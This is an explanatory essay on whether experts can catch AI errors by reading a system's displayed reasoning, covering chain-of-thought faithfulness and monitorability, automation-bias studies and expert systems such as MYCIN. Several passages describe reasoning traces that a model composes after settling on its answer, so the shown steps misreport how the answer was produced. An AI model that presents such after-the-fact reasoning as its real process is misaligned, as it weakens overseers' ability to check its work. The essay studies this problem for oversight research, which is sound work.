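# Can experts catch AI errors by reading the reasoning? Visible intermediate steps in analytic judgement

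## What does it mean to show an analyst how an AI system reached its answer?

An analytic judgement is a reasoned conclusion drawn from incomplete evidence. A physician makes one when she names the most likely cause of a fever before the lab results arrive, as does an intelligence officer when he estimates whether troops near a border will cross it. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the former CIA analyst Zlotnick attributed intelligence analysts' habitual use of "very likely" and "better than even chance" to this shortage of evidence. An analyst has to conclude as much as the evidence supports without going beyond it.

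AI systems now also write analytic assessments, usually in several steps. A system searches for documents, extracts claims from them, rates the sources, weighs the claims and states a conclusion, often with a probability attached. This sequence is called a pipeline, and each step's output is the next step's input. Anything the system produces between the input and the conclusion is an intermediate state, such as an extracted claim, a source rating, a sub-answer or a probability. A closed pipeline shows the reader only the conclusion, while an open one also shows intermediate states, in the hope that an expert will catch errors that the conclusion alone would hide.

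*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) studied people working with an open pipeline for fact-checking. One claim concerned the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a part of world trade law. The system split it into three smaller claims: that the agreement is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it. The system retrieved documents and reached a verdict for each smaller claim, then combined the verdicts. The paper calls the overview of this process global transparency and the documents behind a single verdict local transparency. A reviewer with only the overview can check whether the smaller claims together make up the original one, but she needs the documents or her own knowledge to find out whether any of them is true.

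The claim that a language model "shows its reasoning" can refer to very different displays. Before or alongside an answer, the model writes out steps in ordinary prose, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish this trace from its presentation in an interface, which can be a plain list of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a set of subproblems. The text itself may also change before the user sees it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal activations, the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and an explanation written for the user. They argue that each move towards the user can lose information,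 though they did not measure this. A summary may drop the hedging and backtracking that could have shown a reviewer how shaky the answer was.

### Legible, faithful and verifiable steps

A displayed step can be legible, faithful or verifiable, and it can have any one of these properties while lacking the other two.

A step is legible when the intended reviewer can read and understand it. Suppose a system prints "this source has been accurate in the past" beside its conclusion. The sentence is legible, but it played no part in the result if the system added it after settling on the answer, and nobody can check it if no record of the source's past reports exists.

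A step is faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. For example, one part of a pipeline might rate sources and pass several hundred unlabelled numbers to the next part, and the interface might print them all. The numbers are faithful because they determined the conclusion, but the analyst can't tell what they mean or judge whether they are right.

A step is verifiable when the reviewer can use evidence or knowledge to check, with acceptable effort, whether it is correct. For example, a system might guess an answer and then attach a formal proof of it, thousands of lines long, in a notation the reviewer has never learned. She can verify the proof in seconds with a checking program, even though she does not understand it and the system did not use it to reach the answer.

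Published work does not agree on where to draw these lines. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier definitions of legibility are inconsistent; one is based on whether a human can follow the trace, but uses an AI judge in place of the human. *ReFIne* (2025), which proposes a way of training reasoning models, counts both following an argument and verifying it as interpretability. The properties can also improve together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training a model for faithfulness alone raised its legibility score by 1.5 points on average, although a language model again did the scoring. An average gain is little help to someone examining a particular step.

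None of the three properties is the same as truth. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for faithfulness, tells its annotators to count a trace as faithful "even if some steps contain factual or logical errors". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) asks researchers to check traces for validity as well as faithfulness. A faithful display of a false step is about the best thing a system can give someone looking for errors, because the mistake appears in the trace.

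### One source counted twice

A numerical example shows how a display can help. An AI system has to estimate whether a government will close a port within a month. It starts with a prior probability of 20 per cent, which might be based on how often such closures have happened before. Then it finds two reports that a closure is coming.

To combine them it works with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20 per cent corresponds to 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable it is that this evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, explained the idea with poker chips. One box holds red and blue chips in the proportion 60 to 40, another holds them in the proportion 40 to 60,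 and a gambler does not know which box he has been given. A red chip has a probability of 0.6 if he has the mostly red box and 0.4 if he has the other, so drawing one has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Bayes' theorem, in the form Zlotnick used, gives the rule for updating:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The gambler starts at even odds and moves to 1.5 to 1 in favour of the mostly red box after drawing one red chip. If he draws 12 red and 8 blue, putting each chip back before the next draw, eight of the reds cancel the blues and the other four give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, slightly more than 5 to 1.

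Suppose each of the two reports about the port has a likelihood ratio of 3. The system multiplies the prior odds of 0.25 by 3 for each report, which gives odds of 2.25. It then converts the odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, and 2.25 / 3.25 is about 69 per cent.

However, the second newspaper rewrote the first newspaper's story, so the system has counted the same evidence twice. Given the first report, the second was equally likely whether or not the government meant to close the port, so its additional likelihood ratio is 1.

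| Step | Reports treated as independent | Shared source counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 20% | 20% |
| Prior odds | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Odds after the first report | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |
| Odds after the second report | 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Final probability | 69% | 43% |

Because of the 26-point gap, a policymaker would read that the closure is "likely" when the evidence supports "unlikely". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for how American intelligence agencies write their assessments, and its *Analytic Standards* (2015) define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "unlikely" as 20 to 45 per cent. If the second newspaper had copied most of the story but added one fact of its own, worth a ratio of 1.5, the odds would be 1.125 and the probability 53 per cent. That falls between those two ranges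 and is a "roughly even chance" on ODNI's scale.

Analysts knew the danger of double counting evidence long before language models. In the 1960s Zlotnick took part in CIA research that used Bayes' theorem to replay the months before the Cuban missile crisis. The main technical problem turned out to be deciding what to count as one unit of evidence. The rule he described was to count events rather than reports, and to combine items so closely related in content that appraising them separately would amount to double counting. Up to 1962, more than 200 reports from agents and refugees alleged missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography confirmed none of them. A pipeline that gave 200 such reports a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 each, and multiplied the ratios as if the reports were independent, would shift the odds by a factor of about 190 million.

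The closed version of the port estimate gives an analyst only the figure of 69 per cent, which could come from a careful derivation or a careless one. She may find it surprisingly high, but she has no steps to check. The open version lists the prior, the two reports with their ratios, and a line stating that the system treated the reports as independent. The arithmetic is right, the quotations may be accurate, and a ratio of 3 may be defensible for either report on its own. Only the claim of independence is false. It is an assumption in ODNI's sense, a supposition "used to frame or support an argument", and under ODNI's standards analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of the argument.

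She can learn from that line what the system assumed. To judge whether the assumption holds, she has to know or find out where the reports came from. If the second article credits the first, she can find this out in a few minutes. If both cite unnamed officials, she may have no way of telling. A display that printed only "0.25 × 3 × 3" would reveal the assumption only to a reader who already knew that multiplying the ratios this way requires independence.

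Double counting is also hard to catch by checking evidence one item at a time. The fault in the port estimate lies in the relation between two reports, so a reviewer who inspects each carefully on its own can approve both. Seeing them side by side with their origins helps. This complicates the idea of letting the expert judge the items and the machine combine them, which would be suggested by findings that people appraise a single item of evidence better than they draw a conclusion from the whole body of it. Zlotnick mentioned those findings with some caution. For a related reason, he recommended tabulating all the evidence, since an embarrassingly short table would show both the analyst and the reader how little the estimate rested on.

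### Five conditions for catching an error

For the analyst to catch the double-counted source because the system displayed its steps, five things have to go right:

1. The error leaves a mark in the displayed steps.
2. The displayed steps are the ones that produced the answer.
3. The reviewer examines them.
4. The reviewer can recognise the fault.
5. The reviewer acts on it, without also rejecting sound answers.

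Some errors don't appear in the displayed reasoning. If the system had failed to retrieve a third report in which the government denied the plan, every displayed line could be true and the estimate would still be badly off. A reviewer can notice such an omission only if the display includes what the system searched for and what it discarded, or if the reviewer already knows the missing report exists.

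Faithfulness requires that the steps shown produced the answer. Suppose the system copied "69 per cent" from a commentator's article and composed the calculation afterwards. An analyst who spots the false line about independence would still be right to distrust the conclusion, since the argument offered for it has failed. She can judge that argument without knowing whether it produced the figure. But if the composed steps look sound, she finds no fault in the calculation and accepts a figure whose real origin she never saw. The wording of the steps doesn't reveal which ones mattered either. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, illustrate this with two nearly identical sentences of self-checking from one mathematical trace. They restarted the model repeatedly from points along the trace and counted how often it reached its original answer. One sentence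 left that share unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

Examining an AI system's reasoning takes time, and analysts who already have a finished answer are tempted to skip it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of finding and weighing information oneself, makes them more likely to do so.

Whether a reader recognises a faulty step depends on whether they know its subject matter. Li and colleagues describe a model that inspected a piece of computer code and reported a security flaw. According to its analysis, null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the C language, would make the program reserve too little memory when copying. The analysis is easy to read but wrong, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A jury of three language models,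 given the code and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis, but human reviewers rejected it. Anyone who knows how those functions work can find the fault, while other readers see a competent analysis.

Recognising a fault changes nothing unless the reviewer acts on it. She may notice that the two reports resemble each other but let the figure stand, out of deference or lack of time. She may also overreact and start rejecting every estimate that rests on two reports, even when their sources are independent. She would then catch the port error but also discard much sound work.

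The chance of getting from the error to the correction is a product:

P(catch) = P(mark) × P(produced | mark) × P(examined | mark, produced) × P(recognised | all of these) × P(acted on | all of these)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the probability of meeting one condition when the conditions before it have been met. Because the factors are conditional, multiplying them avoids the mistake in the port estimate, which was to assume independence. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, none of which looks alarming alone, the product is 0.24, so about three errors in four get through.

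The product can never exceed its smallest factor, which is the 0.6 for recognition. Raising that factor to 0.9, perhaps by giving reviewers the original documents, would lift the total to 36 per cent, whereas making every display perfectly faithful would lift it to only 27. The ranking would differ with other values, so the factors have to be measured to know which improvement would help most. The 24 per cent also covers only errors caught by reading the steps. An expert who knows the port may reject a wrong estimate because the conclusion is implausible, whether or not she sees the steps.

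### Which outcomes count as evidence

An experiment on this question needs answers or steps that the researchers know to be right or wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong ones that reviewers report as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones that they report as wrong. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who objects to everything detects every error. Studies of steps can also measure localisation, which is whether the reviewer points to the step that contains the fault. An analyst who writes "69 per cent seems high" has detected the error in the port estimate, but she has to locate it to correct the figure to 43.

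Detection and false alarms describe what reviewers notice and report, while overreliance and underreliance describe what they then do. Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. If reviewers rejected exactly the answers in which they reported an error, the overreliance rate would be one minus the detection rate, and the underreliance rate would equal the false-alarm rate. In practice, people report a fault but accept the answer anyway, or reject an answer without being able to name a fault, so it is worth recording both the errors they report and the answers they accept or reject.

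Overall accuracy combines these outcomes. Suppose a system gets 400 of 500 yes-or-no assessments right, and rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one. A reviewer who accepts everything scores 80 per cent and catches no errors. A reviewer who catches 60 of the 100 errors but wrongly overturns 60 of the 400 correct answers also scores 80 per cent. The difference matters to somebody deciding whether experts can serve as a safeguard, and which reviewer is preferable depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm.

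The same thing happens with real data. In the test by Li and colleagues, a rule that labelled every security analysis by one model as correct would have had an accuracy of 0.53 without detecting a single error, while the jury of language models scored 0.42. Overall figures can also hide the effect that matters here. In a study by He and colleagues, a multi-step display did not improve people's results overall compared with a one-step version, but it did help when the system's advice was misleading.

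Trust differs from reliance. He and colleagues treat trust as an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people, and reliance as behaviour, which researchers measure by watching them. They cite an experiment by Vössing and colleagues in which explaining a system's reasoning raised trust and disclosing its uncertainty lowered it. We can't tell from either change whether people rejected more of the wrong answers. A display that raises trust in right and wrong answers alike will probably increase overreliance.

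A developer who only asks people which reasoning format they like can end up choosing one in which they are worse at spotting errors. Lim and colleagues planted known errors in reasoning traces and showed 50 participants six formats. The format that states a plan and then carries it out drew the most votes for overall preference, 26 per cent, against 22 per cent for a plain step-by-step chain. Yet participants located only 57 per cent of the planted errors with the planned format, compared with 95.5 per cent with the plain chain, and raised false alarms on 19 per cent of the correct traces, compared with 8 per cent. These figures are rough, because each participant judged a format only once in this part of the study, and the participants were recruited through announcements in university classes and were not experts in the subject matter.

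All of these rates need to be compared with the rate at which experts catch errors when they see only the conclusion. If experts who see the steps catch 24 per cent of a system's errors, showing the steps helped only with the errors that experts would have missed if they had seen the conclusion alone.

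## How often do experts miss AI errors when they see only the conclusion?

The rate varies too much between studies for any single figure to serve as the baseline. Students in a simulated cockpit followed about two-thirds of an automated aid's wrong instructions, even though their instruments contradicted them. Clinicians did better in a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine. They accepted about a quarter of the automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

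Part of the variation comes from how researchers count. The simplest method is to take the cases in which the system was wrong and ask how many of them the reviewers also got wrong. But reviewers would have got some of those cases wrong without any system. To find out what the wrong output did to them, researchers also need to know how they perform alone:

harm from wrong output = error rate with wrong output − error rate with no output

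Suppose radiologists misjudge 60 per cent of a set of difficult scans when the system's suggestion is wrong, and 50 per cent of the same scans unaided. The wrong suggestions raise their error rate by only 10 percentage points compared with having no system, but visible steps could help reduce the full 60 per cent. Several of the best-known experiments have no unaided group, so they can't measure how many errors the wrong suggestions add.

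The reviewers in these studies did not see the steps behind the system's output, but nearly all of them could inspect the evidence in the case, such as the gauges, the scan or the pupil's work. Someone reading a one-line forecast from a closed pipeline may have less evidence to check it against.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the aid missed

Research on automation bias distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction or suggestion without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. An analyst who accepts the figure of 69 per cent for the port closure makes an error of commission. If the system never retrieved the government's denial and she doesn't look for one herself, she makes an error of omission.

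Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the matching button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events.

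Half the students did this unaided. The other half had a monitoring aid that announced events and displayed how to respond. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid gave no prompt at six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. The researchers counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button, so the gap reflects a failure to notice rather than confusion about how to respond. At six other events the aid displayed a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

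These students let the aid replace their own monitoring even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94 per cent of events, while their average guess was about 81 per cent.

Because the aid was right so often, the aided students responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with about 84 for the unaided students. The totals don't show how much worse the aided students did on the events the aid missed.

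The participants were students pressing buttons in a simulator, which is very different from analytic judgement, but professionals make errors of commission too. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the display showed a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

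A 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, focused on health care, linked automation bias to users' experience, trust in the system and self-confidence, as well as to workload, task complexity and time pressure. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are reportedly most prone to automation bias when a machine advises that a case is normal, and that people are least likely to catch errors in a system that has generally been reliable. The second tendency is a problem for any plan to rely on human review, because reviewers would be least alert with the systems that organisations are most willing to deploy.

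*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on physicians' diagnostic reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast-screening examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI system failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the system, a drop of 32 points. However, the study was small, and its designers had deliberately filled the test set with examinations on which the system erred.

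### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The most detailed figures on wrong suggestions come from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In their experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, a standard system for classifying breast-imaging findings. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, but it is not a diagnosis. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category they believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

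| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers found the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still failed in over half the cases. The inexperienced readers were also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to accept a suggestion that was too high on the scale.

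At these rates, an inexperienced reader would classify about 62 per cent of the last 40 mammograms correctly. She would have scored 70 per cent by copying every suggestion. The very experienced readers would reach about 71 per cent, barely better than copying. The readers accepted many wrong suggestions and also departed from about a fifth of the right ones.

The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because Dratsch and colleagues compared them with right suggestions and had no unaided readings. Right suggestions probably raised the readers' accuracy above its normal level and wrong ones lowered it below that level, so the 60-point gap combines a benefit with a harm.

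The set-up also differed from clinical practice. The AI system was simulated, and the researchers chose its answers. As Sánchez points out, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The high error rate could bias the result either way, because it gives attentive readers more chances to become suspicious but also means that the researchers selected many cases in which a wrong category might look plausible. Five very experienced radiologists are also too few to estimate precisely how much experience helps.

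Besides a conclusion, the interface could show the result of the image evaluation as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study. An overlay can draw a radiologist's attention to a region, but it doesn't give her a reason for choosing one category over another.

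In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. In some scans, the AI system had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

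The inexperienced readers did 40 percentage points worse with the false marks, while the very experienced readers apparently did no worse. This is more encouraging for experts than the mammography result, but thirty readings per group are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The tasks also differ, because a reader can check a mark on an aneurysm scan by examining one structure, whereas to check a BI-RADS category she has to weigh the whole image again and decide between neighbouring grades.

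### Physicians, teachers and checkers of tables

Diagnosing from a written case is closer to an intelligence officer's analytic judgements than reading a scan is. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors inserted for three of the six patients.

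Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group given advice with errors averaged 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with the errors.

Those averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three patients with sound advice, the raw gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses corresponds to about 29 points on the other three. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.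 Even so, the physicians in the second group were right about most patients, and many of them must have rejected or ignored bad advice.

Every participant in the trial had taken the course, so, as Sánchez notes, the trial can't show that training in AI doesn't help, though it is sometimes read that way. It also had no group that worked without ChatGPT.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts make these errors because they defer more to machines than to people, by changing only the label on a wrong judgement. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece reviewed the same student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a person had given the score and others that an AI system had. They then measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from an objective rating of the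 work.

When the score was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI system ended up 22 per cent further from the objective rating than those who believed it came from a colleague. For example, if the second group finished one point away on average, the first would finish 1.22 points away. When the score was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference. These results measure the effect of the supposed source, not how many wrong scores the teachers left unchanged.

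Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI system as having greater ability and responsibility. That explanation is less certain than the 22 per cent figure, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but could not randomly assign teachers' opinions of the system. *AI blind spot*, a Monash Business School article about the study, adds that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. An organisation might well choose these people first to review an AI system.

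Other evidence suggests that experts don't follow wrong advice mainly because it is labelled as coming from a machine. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. People follow plausible advice from many sources, so much of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

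The kind of error matters as well. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, a checking task that in principle required no expertise. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a value that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it for a given year and "scope". Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, scope 2 the electricity it buys, and scope 3 other indirect emissions. The rules for a correct value were at the bottom of every screen. The researchers had in fact written the values themselves, with errors modelled on those that language models make.

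Participants caught 82 per cent of errors in which the digits were wrong, about 77 per cent of those in which the value came from the wrong row or column, and 31 per cent of those they could see only if they understood the reporting rules. Only 21 per cent of participants accepted a correct value that looked wrong to anybody who did not know that companies can calculate scope 2 emissions in two ways. A lack of knowledge therefore led people to miss real errors and to report false ones, even with the evidence on the same screen.

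Accuracy over the last seven tables was 66 to 68 per cent. Four of the seven values were wrong, so a participant who objected to everything would have scored 57 per cent. Offering half the participants a chance at a bonus made no meaningful difference, and neither did showing three wrong values at the start instead of three right ones. When participants had to type in the correct value after reporting an error, they objected less often to both wrong and right values. Participants who had earlier expressed a dislike of AI and automation missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. They were more accurate overall, though the same suspicion could have made them less accurate in a set with fewer wrong values.

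### Call workers who overrode wrong risk scores

The evidence so far comes mostly from experiments with planted errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a real system that went wrong by accident. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of possible neglect or maltreatment to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarised hundreds of items of administrative data as a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also labelled some cases "mandatory" if the predicted risk of the child's removal from home was high, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate those cases.

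A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to read nonzero items in a family's history as zero. The score on the screen then differed from the one the model should have produced, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with what the workers had done.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label before the tool was introduced, and 71 per cent afterwards. But their decisions matched the recalculated scores better than the scores they saw. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the rest. The two rates would have been the same if the workers had simply followed the displayed scores. The investigations supported their decisions,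 as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families in that range whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated most of the cases that wrongly carried the mandatory label, 57 per cent, compared with 66 per cent of all cases that carried it. That is a real difference, particularly as each decision not to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have warranted an investigation for other reasons, since the workers investigated about 45 per cent of cases overall.

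The tool did not explain its scores, so the workers could not have found the fault by reading its reasoning. But they heard what the caller reported, much of which never entered the calculation, and they could open the county's administrative records, where a family's history was still correct even when the tool had read it as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed and knew how to interpret the raw records. A worker who had heard a worrying call and seen several earlier referrals had grounds to investigate whatever the score.

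An expert can catch an error hidden inside a closed system by forming her own view from evidence the error has not touched, because the system's wrong conclusion will then conflict with that view. She doesn't need to know where the system went wrong. The workers made better decisions than the display implied in case after case without locating the fault, and they may not have realised that the scores were faulty at all.

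Independent evidence isn't enough by itself, since Skitka's students had accurate gauges and the radiologists had the mammograms. One likely difference is that the hotline workers had to take the call as part of their job, so they received some of the evidence whether or not they chose to check the score. The students could rely on the aid for monitoring while they concentrated on the joystick. The hotline workers also faced real consequences and knew that the score was only one of several considerations. The hotline study was retrospective, so it can't separate these explanations. Workers hired after the tool arrived might have relied on it more.

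De-Arteaga and colleagues considered what would have happened if the tool had displayed the inputs to each score. Workers might have noticed zeros where they knew there was a history, and the county might have found the fault sooner. Or they might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records, and so missed more of the children whose scores were too low.

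## Do decision aids that show their analysis work better than those that only recommend?

Decision aids that show their analysis instead of a recommendation usually do less damage when they are wrong than aids that only recommend. Adding an explanation to a recommendation has mostly failed to help people reject the wrong ones. The evidence for both claims comes from cockpits, laboratories and online experiments, and largely predates language models that write out their reasoning. An early example is a medical program whose users could ask to see its rules.

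### Following a wrong diagnosis back to a rule

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for patients with meningitis or bacteria in the blood. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. Under one rule, if an organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow only without oxygen, there was suggestive evidence that it was *Bacteroides*. The rule's certainty factor, a measure of the strength of this evidence, was 0.6 out of a maximum of 1.

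MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that concluded with an identification, then tried to establish whether each rule's conditions were met by applying further rules or asking the physician. When the program asked a question, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the goal that rule served, and repeating the command eventually showed the goal of the whole consultation. The physician could type HOW to see the rules and findings behind a conclusion.

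Suppose somebody had entered the *Bacteroides* rule without the condition about oxygen. A physician then gets a report that names *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.8, for an organism that her laboratory grew in open air. *Bacteroides* can't grow there, so she knows that the answer is wrong. She types HOW and sees two rules, the faulty one with a factor of 0.6 and another with 0.5. MYCIN combined two supporting pieces of evidence like this:

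combined certainty = first factor + second factor × (1 − first factor)

Here that gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The faulty rule lists only the stain and the shape, and both fit the organism. She notices that the rule has no condition about oxygen and adds one. The rule no longer applies, so the certainty drops to 0.5. That is still too high for an organism that can't be *Bacteroides*, so she examines the other rule.

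Randall Davis, who developed these commands, also wrote TEIRESIAS, a companion program that helped specialists correct the rules. *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a chapter about TEIRESIAS, gives an example in which an expert noticed that the main program had misidentified organisms and used the explanation commands to track down the problem himself. It then repeats the case with TEIRESIAS directing the search, until the expert has added a new rule.

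The method worked because the program displayed the same rule it had executed. According to the chapter *Methods for Generating Explanations*, the explanation component had access to the rules and to a record of every deduction in the consultation. Each rule was also a short medical claim that a specialist could judge from her own knowledge.

However, the expert in the TEIRESIAS example already knew from the conclusion that something was wrong, and the displayed steps only helped him locate the fault. The example is also a demonstration rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how many faulty rules physicians would find if they had no reason to doubt the conclusion, or how many sound rules they would blame.

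Davis himself pointed out a further limit. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* recounts that MYCIN could not answer other senses of the question "why" because it held no justifications for its rules. A physician could find out which rule the program was using, but if she did not already know why the rule should be true, she had to look elsewhere.

### Leaving the last step to the person

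MYCIN went all the way from laboratory findings to a recommended drug. Other aids stop earlier and leave the rest to their users. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages, illustrated here with the port closure:

1. Acquiring information: the system collects reports about the port.
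2. Analysing it: the system combines the reports into a probability of closure.
3. Selecting a decision: the system recommends that a shipping company reroute its vessels.
4. Acting: the system sends the new routes to the ships.

A status display shows the user only an analysis of the situation, while a command display also recommends what to do about it.

A status display can hide as many steps as a recommendation does, because what it shows, such as a diagnosis or the figure of 69 per cent for the port closure, is itself a product of analysis. The difference between status displays and recommendations is therefore not quite the difference between an open and a closed pipeline. Experiments with status displays show what happens when people have to draw the final inference themselves, but not whether they can check the inferences before it.

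In an aircraft-identification task, *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) compared giving participants information about an aircraft's status with giving them a recommendation. Both kinds of aid helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, performance suffered least among participants who had only status information.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested the same distinction with pilots in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. A stall caused by ice on the tail calls for nearly the opposite response to one caused by ice on the wing, so confusing the two is dangerous. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed information about the icing, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

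Accurate information improved the pilots' handling of the ice with either display. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than unaided pilots, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A status display does not guarantee the right action, because pilots who receive a false description of the situation can reason correctly from it and still do the wrong thing.

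One plausible reason for the difference is that a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to work out a response, and while doing so may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with ice there. A pilot who reads an instruction can follow it without thinking about where the ice is.

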